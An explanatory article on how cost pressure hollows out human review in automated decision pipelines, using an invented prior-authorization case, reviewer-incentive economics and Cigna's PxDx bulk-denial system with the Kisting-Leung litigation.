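# How cost pressure strips human review out of automated decision pipelines

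## Where people sit in an automated decision pipeline

An automated decision pipeline is a sequence of steps in which software scores, sorts or decides cases, with people involved at some steps. Health insurers use such pipelines to decide which treatments to pay for, online platforms to decide which posts to remove, and benefits agencies to decide who gets money and who must pay it back. Some of the software uses machine learning, but much of it is older and simpler, using if-then rules to compare a request with written criteria.

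The use of AI in decisions is already common in American health insurance. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of US state insurance regulators, surveyed large health insurers in 2024. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44% of those insurers used AI to adjudicate claims and 37% used it for prior authorization, in which an insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay.

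Human review means that a person examines a single case and can change the outcome, before or after it takes effect. A clerk who reads every file but cannot alter the result is not reviewing, and neither is a doctor who has full authority but never opens the file. Reviewers have to be paid, so any organisation short of money has a standing reason to do less review.

### One request, step by step

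Dana Reyes is an invented patient with health insurance through her employer. Her doctor wants an MRI of her lower back, and her insurer pays for one only after six weeks of physiotherapy. Reyes has done the six weeks, but the only record is a faxed note from a small clinic.

At intake, the doctor's office faxes the request and the records, and software turns the fax into text and extracts the facts needed to apply the insurer's rule. Such tools are in use, according to MACPAC's *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a report to Congress from the commission that advises it on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. In Reyes's case the software misreads the fax and records no physiotherapy. The doctor's staff could correct the mistake in a minute, but they can see only what they sent, and nobody at the insurer is checking the file at this stage.

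Next, a program scores the request between 0 and 1 for how clearly it meets the criteria. Reyes's request scores 0.55, but would have scored 0.95 if the fax had been read correctly. Requests that score above a threshold, here 0.80, go through without a human reading them. A manager chose that threshold, and the choice may be the most consequential human decision in the pipeline, although it isn't about any particular patient. Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 requests a month and 7,000 score above 0.80, leaving 3,000 for reviewers. If the manager lowers the threshold to 0.70 and another 1,000 requests clear it, the reviewers' workload falls by a third. The manager sees totals and costs without seeing Reyes's file, and the reviewer who reads her file can't change the threshold.

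The system automatically approves requests above the threshold, in a median of 29 seconds for a vendor cited by MACPAC. The rest go to a person. By their own account, the states and insurance plans that MACPAC interviewed all have a human make every denial on medical grounds. One state's system, however, automatically rejects requests for administrative reasons, such as an incomplete form, with instructions for the provider to resubmit.

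A promise that a clinician reads every medical denial can leave out a great many denials, because insurers also deny claims on administrative grounds. KFF, a US health policy research organisation, analysed plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). Administrative grounds made up 25% of the reasons those insurers gave for denying in-network claims, and lack of medical necessity only 5%. The figures cover claims filed after treatment, so the mix for prior authorization may differ.

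Reyes's request falls below the threshold and goes to a reviewer, usually a nurse or a doctor. The screen shows a software-written summary ("no physiotherapy on record"), a proposed denial and a link to the original fax. The reviewer can approve the scan, refuse it, approve something less or ask for more documents. If she opens the fax, she will find the record of physiotherapy and approve the scan. Her approval would be an override, which is a decision that differs from the software's proposal. The override rate is the share of reviewed cases in which this happens. The denial will look right if she reads only the summary, because the facts given there support it. This arrangement in particular worries Mello and colleagues, who want insurers to attest that a medical professional decides complex cases without an AI tool first summarising the file and recommending a denial.

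Suppose she denies it. Reyes then gets a notice, which software may have drafted. The eCFR's *Claims procedure*, the federal regulation for employer plans, normally gives the insurer 15 days to decide a request made before treatment. A denial must give the specific reasons and the plan provisions behind them, describe any further material needed to complete the claim, and explain how to appeal. The insurer must also supply, or offer free of charge, any internal rule it relied on and its clinical reasoning. Only now can Reyes see that the insurer thinks she skipped her physiotherapy.

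She has 180 days to appeal for a fresh decision on her case. On paper, the appeal is the best-designed human check in the sequence. The person deciding it must be neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate, must give the first decision no deference, must consider new documents, and must consult a suitably trained health professional if the denial rested on medical judgment. KFF found that patients appealed fewer than 1% of roughly 85 million in-network denials in 2024, and that insurers upheld 66% of the denials appealed, which means internal appeals overturned about one denial in a thousand. The reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that change on appeal, was about a third, but it can't be used to estimate the share of all denials that are wrong, because people who appeal are not a random sample of people with denials.

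Months later, an auditor may pull a batch of closed cases. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment list from the European Data Protection Supervisor, suggests sampling at a fixed rate, such as 10% of decision logs, and including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. An auditor can notice patterns that no single reviewer would, such as faxed requests failing twice as often as electronic ones, and can get the software fixed, but this helps Reyes only if the insurer reopens her case.

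Outside auditors generally see less. State officials told MACPAC that they might detect a plan's automation only when it visibly changed the denial figures. Regulators have begun to develop better tools. Insurance Business reports in *Cuban-Andreessen AI spat puts health insurers' use of AI in the spotlight* that 12 states have piloted a tool for evaluating insurers' AI systems since March 2026.

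### Before, during and after

People at different points in this sequence have different kinds of power over the outcome. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies them by their causal role. A person is a "gate" if nothing happens until they approve it, and a "switch" if the system runs by default and they can step in to stop or change an output. A periodic audit changes only later decisions. Reyes's reviewer is a gate. A supervisor who watches the automatic approvals on a dashboard and can halt them is a switch, and "monitoring" here means this kind of supervision. The length of the delay doesn't affect the classification. If an insurer holds its decisions for a week and releases them only after someone has checked the batch, that person is still a gate.

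Under this scheme, a mandatory sign-off remains a gate however routine it becomes, so a reviewer who approves everything unread occupies the same position in the diagram as one who reads every page. Rubber-stamping means formally approving the software's output without an examination that could detect an error. It can happen one case at a time. Bulk sign-off is a cruder arrangement in which a reviewer approves many automated decisions with a single action, such as clicking one button below a list of fifty proposed denials.

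Baum and Laux accept that a person needs the capacity, information and authority to make use of a position in the pipeline. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) similarly distinguishes "meaningful" oversight, which improves the decisions, from a symbolic gesture. Statutes also make distinctions, but not all in the same way.

### Three ways review disappears

An organisation can abolish the reviewer's post, so cases that used to wait for a person go straight from score to outcome. This is the easiest change for an outsider to find because it shows up in staffing tables, budgets, redundancy notices and case logs with no reviewer's name in them.

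An organization can also keep its reviewers and give them more cases. Headcount stays flat, so caseload per reviewer is the number to ask for. A reviewer with 40 cases in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. With 400 cases, she has 72 seconds for each if she takes no breaks, and she probably won't open Reyes's fax.

A reviewer may also stay in place, perhaps even with a manageable caseload, but stop examining the cases. The software provides a convenient summary and a proposed answer, and it has been right often enough that opening the file feels like wasted effort. Researchers call the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence automation bias. Staffing and caseload figures may still look healthy, but the change shows up in the time stamps, which record the seconds between opening a case and closing it, and sometimes in a log of whether anyone opened the underlying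 documents.

In practice these overlap, since a heavy enough caseload turns most reviewers into rubber stamps. None of the traces proves harm by itself. Insurers say that automating simple approvals gives reviewers more time for difficult requests, and where that is true, the number of reviewers may fall while the time spent on each case rises. Anyone judging a staff cut therefore also needs the caseload and the time stamps.

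### What a reviewer needs in order to catch an error

The detection rate is the share of the software's errors that a reviewer catches and corrects. The reviewer needs four things for this rate to rise much above zero.

- **Time** to examine the case. The EDPS checklist asks whether operators have a maximum workload for each shift, and whether they have other tasks to do during oversight.
- **Information** beyond the software's own conclusion. Reyes's reviewer can find the mistake only in the fax, because the summary repeats it.
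- **Competence**, both in the subject and in the ways the software tends to fail. In the Basque Country, the EDPS reports, judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret a tool that scores the risk of severe partner violence, and in some instances followed it uncritically.
- **Authority** to change the outcome, and to do so without paying for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts the test well: overriding should carry no career cost under a throughput metric, meaning a quota or score that rewards reviewers for the number or speed of cases closed.

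*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) divides the requirements differently, into causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is close to authority, and epistemic access includes information and competence. Self-control means control over one's own actions, which exhaustion undermines, so it depends partly on time. Fitting intentions, the wish to do the job properly, have no exact counterpart among authority, information, competence and time, but employers have considerable influence over them. For example, a reviewer whose bonus depends on speed may have full formal power to override decisions but little wish to do so.

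Poland's public employment service fell short on all four. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got, and client advisers had the right to override it. According to the EDPS, the advisers had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in. The system presented its results in a form that made them hard to check against the person's circumstances. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

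### How much each kind of evidence proves

Organisations rarely announce that their reviewers have stopped reading, so the evidence comes from many sources and varies widely in quality. The table ranks the main kinds of evidence, strongest first, by how well they show what happened inside a named organisation.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Court findings of fact | What happened in the matters before the court | Narrow; limited to the parties and the legal question |
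| Official inquiries that can compel testimony | Who decided what, and what they knew | Usually come late, after a scandal |
| Audits of sampled cases | How often decisions were wrong | Only as good as the sample and the files |
| Internal company documents | What managers measured, ordered and hoped to save | Whoever leaks or files them chooses which ones |
| Workers' testimony | What the job was like day to day | Memory, grievance, small numbers |
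| Companies' public statements | The official policy | Self-interest; hard to check |
| Pleadings | What one side alleges | Untested |

Pleadings, the documents in which the parties to a lawsuit set out their claims, rank lowest because they contain allegations rather than findings, though many of the most vivid details come from them. An American judge who refuses to dismiss a case early on has generally only assumed that the alleged facts are true, in order to decide whether they would break the law. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes a case in which the US Labor Department accused a large claims administrator of denying claims automatically and in bulk, without evaluating them individually. The case ended in a settlement and a fund for patients whose claims were improperly denied. A settlement is stronger evidence than an accusation alone,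 because defendants do not usually pay without a reason, but it ordinarily leaves the disputed facts undecided. The class actions over insurers' algorithms that the same analysis mentions were still in the courts in May 2026.

Experiments do not fit in the ranking. They can show more clearly than any lawsuit that a condition causes reviewers to miss errors, but they cannot show that a particular insurer created that condition. In a 2023 study that the EDPS summarises, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. The study is good evidence of automation bias in specialists, but weaker evidence about a nurse with 400 insurance files to review.

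The most useful comparison for health insurance would be between the rates of wrongful denials with and without automation, but according to MACPAC, no study has made it. Someone like Reyes can show that her own denial was a mistake, but nobody yet knows whether automation made such mistakes more common.

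## When checking a case costs more than it saves

An insurer that pays a nurse to read Dana Reyes's fax is buying a chance of catching a mistake. Let c be the cost of one real review, p the probability that the software is wrong about the case, d the detection rate, and L what an uncorrected error costs the decision-maker. A review catches an error with probability p × d and saves L each time it does, so it pays for itself when

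p × d × L > c

Suppose the nurse costs $100 an hour and needs 12 minutes to read a file properly, so each review costs $20 (c). The software is wrong in 5% of the denials it proposes (p), and she catches 80% of its errors (d). Out of 1,000 files, 50 contain a wrongful denial and she corrects 40 of them, at a total cost of $20,000, or $500 per correction. Review saves the insurer money if each uncaught wrongful denial would cost it more than $500. Reyes and these numbers are invented, but c ÷ (p × d) gives the break-even loss for any real pipeline.

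### Whose loss counts

If the scan costs $600 and going without it costs Reyes $2,600 in pain, lost work and later treatment, a wrongful denial causes a combined net loss of $2,000. Each careful review by the nurse then prevents an average of $80 of harm (0.05 × 0.8 × $2,000) and costs $20, so it is worth doing when everyone's losses are counted.

The insurer's own accounts look different, because it keeps the $600 if the denial stands. It pays for the scan only if Reyes appeals and wins. It also bears the cost of handling her appeal, and perhaps a penalty. Write S for the price of the treatment, a for the share of wrongful denials that patients appeal, r for the share of those appeals that succeed, h for the cost of handling one, and F for the average penalty per wrongful denial. Then

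L = a × h + F − S × (1 − a × r)

L is negative at real appeal rates. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public insurance programme for older people, patients appealed 11.5% of prior authorization denials in 2024, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). With those rates, a handling cost of $300 and no penalty, L is about −$510. In the federal marketplace plans, where patients appealed roughly 0.3% of in-network denials, it is about −$598. In both cases, the insurer would lose money on the nurse's reviews even if she were unpaid. At the Medicare Advantage rates, each careful review costs the insurer about $40, half in her wages and half in denials she reverses, but has a net benefit of $60 when everyone is counted.

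These rates cover all denials, and patients probably appeal wrongful ones more often and win more of those appeals. But even if every patient with a wrongful denial appealed and won, L would rise only to the $300 handling cost, still short of the $500 break-even, because a successful appeal merely makes the insurer pay what it already owed. A penalty could make up the difference. At Medicare Advantage appeal rates, F would have to average $1,010 per wrongful denial, so a regulator who catches one in a hundred would have to charge $101,000 for each one it catches. KFF notes that the federal government has so far not used its data on marketplace plans' denials to oversee insurers.

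Other costs raise L by amounts that outsiders can't easily measure. Employers may switch insurers after enough complaints, patients may sue, and an insurer that covers Reyes for years may end up paying for surgery that an early scan would have avoided. The sign of L also depends on the kind of error. A wrongful approval costs the insurer the full $600, so it has a commercial reason to check expensive approvals. Other organizations face similar asymmetries. A platform that removes a lawful post annoys one user but may be fined for leaving an unlawful one up. A benefits agency that demands money from someone who owes nothing keeps the money unless that person objects.

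### Better software and more cases

Using the $2,000 loss that counts everyone, a 12-minute review costs more than it saves when p falls below 1.25%. If the vendor's next release is wrong in only 0.5% of cases, each review costs $20 and prevents an average of $8 of harm. A nurse who checks just as carefully as before finds four errors in 1,000 files instead of 40, or fewer if she becomes less alert as errors become rare. Her manager sees many weeks in which her reviews change nothing.

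The manager's conclusion depends on the 0.5% figure being right. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who decides how long to check an AI draft by weighing the time spent checking against the time an escaped error would take up later. In the paper's main example, an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten to repair, and 600 to deal with if it escapes. Checking then takes more time than it saves once the error rate is below about 0.85%. Above that rate, a worker who knows the true error rate checks just enough to let errors through at a constant 0.85%, so better software makes the work faster but doesn't reduce the rate at which errors get through.

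Establishing that the software has crossed the threshold takes a lot of checking. Lijo calculates that 95% confidence requires 352 audited drafts with no errors. When the true error rate is above 8.5%, a worker who thinks the software is ten times more reliable than it is appears to save about 12 minutes a task, but loses everyone 33.5 minutes once the extra errors are counted. An experiment found the same pattern with AI reviewers, which may not behave as people do. A reviewer model checked figures in AI-written briefs against company filings. When its instructions understated the error rate tenfold, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

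Higher volume raises the total cost of review even when p stays the same. Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024, up from 49.8 million the year before, as enrolment grew. At $20 each, human review of every request would cost over $1 billion a year, and reviewing only the 4.1 million denied requests would cost $82 million. Growth doesn't change whether a single review is worthwhile, because the harm prevented rises in proportion to the cost. But few managers get a review budget that grows with the caseload, so reviewers have less time for each file.

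Cheaper and better software may bring in more cases. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output where errors are costly, argues that accuracy gains lower the error rate but can raise the number of submissions, and that hiring reviewers adds capacity without slowing the growth in what they must review. It recommends charging heavy submitters for the reviewing time they use. That might suit a journal with too many manuscripts to review, but it suits health insurance less well because the sickest patients generate many of the requests.

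### When the law requires a signature

By this calculation, an insurer would never choose to have a nurse review proposed denials. Insurers use clinicians for this partly because many rules require a clinician's decision before a medical denial. Where such a rule applies, the insurer is paying for a signature, and the cheapest way to get one that looks lawful is to have the clinician sign quickly.

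The table shows what happens as the invented insurer cuts the time per file. It uses a detection curve that Lijo borrows from search theory. In each extra minute, a reviewer finds the same share of the remaining errors, and the curve is fitted here so that a reviewer finds 80% of errors in 12 minutes. The insurer's L is −$510 and the loss to everyone is $2,000.

| Time per file | Cost per file (c) | Detection rate (d) | Errors caught in 1,000 files | Net effect on insurer, per file | Net effect on everyone, per file |
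|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | $20 | 80% | 40 | −$40 | +$60 |
| 72 seconds | $2 | 15% | 7 | −$6 | +$13 |
| 10 seconds | $0.28 | 2% | 1 | −$1 | +$2 |

The best review length for everyone combined is about fifteen and a half minutes, but the best length for the insurer is only the time it takes to sign. Every cut in c also lowers d. The bottom row probably overstates detection, because the curve assumes that the search starts at once, whereas Reyes's reviewer could spend all ten seconds opening the fax. The insurer would then have a named clinician on every denial and a detection rate near zero.

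### Why careful reading is hard to buy

If a regulator makes L large and positive, the insurer does want its errors caught, but it still has to get its reviewers to look for them. It can count closed files much more easily than it can tell whether anyone read them.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, analyzed an employee who divides her effort among several tasks, some of which her employer can measure well and others badly or not at all. Any bonus on a well-measured task draws effort away from the rest. An employer who needs both kinds of task done may therefore do best to pay a fixed wage, even with a good measure of output and staff who respond strongly to bonuses. A reviewer paid $2 a file would earn $10 an hour if she spent 12 minutes on each file and $100 an hour if she spent 72 seconds. A salary removes that incentive to rush, unless her manager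 fires people who miss a throughput target, but it works only to the extent that she is willing to read carefully without extra pay.

Paying for accuracy can get reviewers to read files, but the bonus has to grow as the software improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* calls this the "human-AI contracting paradox", a result from the business-school researchers Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. Suppose reading a file costs the reviewer $4 worth of effort. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, she is right on 95% of files when she approves everything and on 99% when she reads them. Reading is then worth the effort only if she earns a bonus of at least $100 per correct file. If the software is wrong 0.5% of the time, reading raises her accuracy from 99.5% to 99.9%, and the bonus has to be at least $1,000.

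Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that more sophisticated accuracy bonuses don't solve the problem. If pay rises linearly with accuracy and the worker is risk-neutral, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. Any other rule based only on the accuracy of the finished work, including random spot checks and comparisons between reviewers, also requires payments that grow without limit as p approaches zero.

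Their solution is for the employer to make the software give a wrong answer on a small, random share of cases and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one corrected. If 2% of files carry a planted error and each catch earns $250, careful reading earns the reviewer 0.02 × 0.8 × $250, or $4 a file, however good the software is. A seeded-error test, which uses planted errors to measure the detection rate, can therefore also serve as a pay scheme. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to look only for the fakes. An employer with a negative L has no reason to plant any.

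How hard a person works on a decision also depends on who has the final say. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) model an organisation that must give the final say to either a person or an AI system. The person's chance of finding out which option is best depends on her effort, while the AI's chance is fixed and requires no effort. Whoever has the final say but doesn't know the answer takes the other's recommendation. The person works hardest when her work is most likely to change the outcome, so she puts in at least as much effort with the final say as without it. Her effort falls as the AI improves, whoever has the final say, which the paper calls falling "asleep at the wheel".

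A better AI can therefore leave the organisation worse off. In the paper's simplest version, if the person and the organisation want the same thing, the organisation gets the full payoff with no AI. With an AI that finds the best option half the time, the person halves her effort and the payoff falls to 75%, and only a perfect AI restores the full payoff. Athey and colleagues conclude that, to keep its staff making an effort, an organisation might sensibly choose a less reliable system than it could have, or one whose recommendations they dislike. But if people's goals are far enough from the organisation's, it should give the AI the final say, regardless of how that affects their effort.

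This is theory without data, and the one large test among the more recent papers found a weaker effect. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid people recruited online to judge whether statements were true, showing them a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's assessment was certain than when it was 50–50. But seeing the assessment raised their accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%, so hiding it to keep them alert would have made them less accurate. These were amateurs who earned 35 cents for each correct answer and had no quota, so an insurance nurse may respond differently.

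In *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), the worker, rather than the organisation, decides whether to hand a task to the AI and how hard to check the result. She has less at stake in a correct outcome than her employer does. Small differences in her skill at checking, or in the AI's quality, can switch her abruptly from checking properly to not checking at all. A worker who is poor at spotting errors may rationally hand over more than her employer would like. On this account, a reviewer who never opens the fax need not have automation bias, and training her to distrust the software would do little while her pay and workload stayed the same.

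### The case for spending less on review

Money spent on review could lower premiums or pay for care. If the software is wrong in 0.5% of cases, careful review of 100,000 files costs $2 million and prevents $800,000 of harm. The $1.2 million difference would pay for 2,000 scans like Reyes's. Refusing treatment that patients don't need also saves money. KFF reports that prior authorization for scheduled, non-emergency ambulance rides saved Medicare about $650 million over four years, in a trial designed to maintain access and quality of care.

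Reviewers also introduce errors, which p × d × L leaves out. A nurse who catches 80% of the errors in software that is wrong 5% of the time corrects 40 decisions per 1,000 files. If she also wrongly overrides 4.2% of the software's correct decisions, she introduces about 40 new errors. When the software's error rate is 0.5%, a false override rate of 0.4% is enough to cancel the benefit of her review, assuming both kinds of error do equal harm.

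In the fact-checking experiment, participants beat the AI when it was unsure, scoring 62% on statements where it would have done no better than chance. They did worse than the AI when it was confident, largely because they trusted their own judgment too much. The best policy was to let the AI decide alone when its probability that a statement was true was below 33% or above 69%, and to send the rest to people. This policy was 74.9% accurate, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone and 72.3% for people deciding every case with the AI's help.

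In an August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues recalculated the policy for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, with web access. The AI alone scores 86.4%, and putting a person on every case would lower that to a predicted 83.0%. The best policy still sends 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5%, but its advantage over full automation shrinks from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. At the hypothetical nurse's rate of $20 a check, each additional correct answer would cost about $700, up from about $400. The 2026 figures are predictions that assume people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from the old one.

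So there is a reasonable argument for concentrating review on uncertain cases and automating the rest. It depends on scores that accurately reflect the chance of error, and a misread fax can produce a high confidence score as easily as a low one. It also depends on using the $2,000 loss in the calculation. An insurer that uses −$510 instead will cut review of denials at any error rate, including the 5% at which each careful reading was worth $80, and it can describe both cuts as efficiency. The savings may slightly lower premiums for all its members, but the losses fall on the few whose denials were wrong, most of whom never appeal.

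## Bulk sign-off: Cigna's PxDx system

Cigna covers or administers health plans for about 18 million people. According to internal documents described in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by the American news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, Cigna's doctors used a system called PxDx to refuse more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. They reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, compared with at least ten seconds per review in the invented insurer's table. Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. Two proposed class actions over PxDx are in federal court.

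### How a claim passes through PxDx

PxDx is short for "procedure to diagnosis". Dana Reyes needed approval before her scan, but PxDx handles bills for care that patients have already had. Each bill carries a procedure code and a diagnosis code. Software checks a list to see whether Cigna accepts the procedure as medically necessary for that diagnosis. For a vitamin D blood test, the list has more than 200 accepted diagnosis codes, according to Cigna's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically.

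If a claim's procedure and diagnosis don't match, the software flags the claim for denial and passes it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to decide claims. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed these denials in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said, or a fifth of a second each. The patient then gets a letter, signed by a doctor, stating that the treatment was not medically necessary.

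Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland with persistent bone pain, got such a letter after a $350 vitamin D test in late 2021. The test had found a deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without an earlier test. Seven months after the blood draw, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. One case can't show how often PxDx denials are wrong, but this one shows that some errors can't be detected from a pair of codes but can be found in the patient's file, and that a second reviewer with access to the records can still miss them.

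The medical directors therefore lacked information as well as time. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims reached them without basic information such as the patient's race and gender. A director could not have learned from the codes why van Terheyden's doctor ordered the test, even with an hour to study them.

### What the documents record

The main document is a spreadsheet that lists the number of cases each Cigna medical director handled, in a column headed "PxDx". Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that these numbers count denials. One director rejected about 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, and two others rejected more than 80,000 and more than 63,000. The directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases.

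At 1.2 seconds each, the company's 300,000 denials over two months would have taken 100 hours in total. The director who handled 121,000 of them would have needed about 40 hours, or one working week. At the hypothetical nurse's pace of 12 minutes a file, all 300,000 would have taken 60,000 hours, which is more than 170 full-time reviewers could complete in the same two months. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the design of PxDx, told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors.

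The numbers cover only two months, and Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about them. Cigna's lawyers called the 1.2-second average inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case, but gave no other figure.

The same filing contains Cigna's description of the doctors' work. A medical director reviews the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim", and approves the denial if he or she agrees with it. This resembles the former doctors' account, because everything Cigna names comes from the bill or its own policy, and nothing from the patient's medical record. The two sides disagree about whether the directors looked at each claim at all, and whether looking at the codes would be enough. The average time per claim can't fully settle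 the first point, because a doctor facing fifty vitamin D tests with the same unlisted diagnosis might reasonably consider them together and then sign all fifty denials.

### How cheap denials changed what Cigna paid for

Cigna hired Muney around 2010 to look for savings. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary medical denial cost a few hundred dollars to process because staff entered the claim, a nurse screened it and a medical director reviewed it. It was cheaper to pay small claims, so the cost of human review protected patients who had them. Refusing a $200 test, for example, would have cost Cigna at least as much as paying for it. Muney said his group had already built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare, another large insurer. UnitedHealthcare did not directly address whether it uses one.

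In a 2014 presentation, Cigna officials considered whether to add autonomic nervous system testing, which can detect nerve damage from diabetes and autoimmune diseases, to the PxDx list. The test costs a few hundred dollars, and Cigna was paying for it in every case without review. The officials estimated that PxDx would turn down more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million in medical costs. Nobody has published the actual results.

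The forecast saving comes to about $135 per denial. If an ordinary denial cost $300 to issue, Cigna would have spent $5.3 million to save $2.4 million. At the 2022 pace, doctors could sign all 17,800 denials in about six hours. Even at an assumed $200 an hour, their time would cost about $1,200 a year, or 7 cents a denial. Cigna added the test to the list, although the presentation acknowledged that the change would "create a negative customer experience" and might raise patients' out-of-pocket costs.

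Cigna could still have saved money if its doctors had spent far longer than 1.2 seconds on each claim. At the same assumed wage, twelve minutes of a doctor's time costs $40, so properly reading every flagged nerve-test claim would have cost about $700,000 more and left about $1.7 million of the saving. This assumes Cigna could have kept the other costs of an ordinary denial low, though fetching patients' records might have made that impossible. But once a quick signature seemed to be enough, spending the extra $700,000 would mainly have left Cigna with more claims to pay.

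Appeals would hardly have changed the result. In another document, Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, which for the nerve test means 890 appeals a year. If each appeal cost $300 to handle and Cigna lost every one, paying back $135 each time, it would still keep about $2 million. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who had no part in developing PxDx, described how the economics look to an insurer: "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?"

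Muney defended the system, saying it was designed to stop payment for care that Cigna considered unneeded or even harmful, that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, and that everyone gains when health care costs less. If the list is medically sound and the codes are correct, opening the file adds cost without changing the decision. In the review formula, p is how often those conditions fail, and neither Cigna nor its critics have published a measurement of it for PxDx.

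Muney was certain that PxDx had saved billions of dollars, though he offered no accounts to support this. Cigna is still looking for savings of this size. Pifer Parduhn (2026) reported in *Cigna unveils $3B productivity initiative, including use of AI* that the company announced a $3 billion productivity plan in September 2026, with automation and AI among its methods.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna makes these points in its fullest public defence:

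- PxDx applies to only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures that Cigna covers for specific diagnoses, such as chemical peels, dermabrasion and vitamin D tests.
- It denies nobody care, because the patient has already had the treatment.
- It speeds up payment to doctors. Cigna automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through it, and PxDx denials are under 1% of all its claims.
- Most patients pay nothing extra after a denial, because doctors in Cigna's network should not bill them for the refused amount.
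- A doctor can resubmit the claim with an updated diagnosis code, or appeal.
- The software matches codes and involves no algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning.
- Medicare and other insurers use similar processes, and Cigna goes further than Medicare by having medical directors review the mismatches.
- The savings go to Cigna's clients, such as employers, and its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

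Several of these points are compatible with what the documents show. If 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims that went through PxDx, the system handled five million claims in two months and paid 4.7 million. At that rate, it would still deny 1.8 million claims a year. The immediate harm is financial. When a network doctor can't bill the patient, the doctor bears the loss, but patients who go outside the network may have to pay.

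Cigna is right that PxDx is not AI. In a press release three days after the first lawsuit, Cigna (2023) also denied that the system was "an algorithm", although a fixed rule for comparing codes is an algorithm in the ordinary computing sense. The label matters little, since a lookup table can replace a doctor's judgment as completely as a neural network can.

The comparison with Medicare is weaker. Medicare and Medicaid automatically stop wrongly coded claims, but according to ProPublica, their system does not deny payment on medical grounds. Cigna gives medical reasons in its denial letters, and many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it on those grounds.

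Many employers pay their staff's medical claims themselves and hire a company like Cigna to run the plan. When Cigna refuses a treatment under such a plan, the employer keeps the money, and a wrongful denial costs Cigna only the handling of any appeal, plus any penalty. With a 5% appeal rate, $300 per appeal and no penalty, a wrongful denial would cost Cigna an average of $15. A careful reviewer who corrected one file in 25 would therefore save Cigna 60 cents a file, so the company would have no direct financial reason to pay for the reading. The employers would also want lower claims costs. In a follow-up article, ProPublica noted that Cigna had provided no evidence of how much PxDx saved or how much of that it passed on.

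### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

The first article prompted questions from regulators and Congress. ProPublica reported that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, then chair of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, asked Cigna for its legal memoranda on PxDx and for counts of denials and appeals. She noted that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five prior authorization denials and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. These rates are a reason to request the PxDx figures but can't replace them, because they concern a different product and a different stage of care.

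Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. The *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) names six plaintiffs and alleges that Cigna's doctors signed off on denials in batches, although its policies promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Under ERISA, the federal law on employer benefit plans, the plaintiffs claimed that Cigna owed them the refused benefits and had breached its fiduciary duty, the legal duty to run the plans according to their terms and in members' interests. They also brought a claim under California's law against unfair business practices.

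In his March 2025 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California decided which claims could go ahead.

| Claim | Kisting-Leung, Thornhill, Bredlow | Rentsch | Dababneh, Abbas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused benefits | Dismissed | Dismissed | Dismissed |
| Breach of fiduciary duty | Dismissed: no standing | Allowed | Allowed |
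| California unfair competition | Dismissed: no standing | Dismissed: too late | Allowed |

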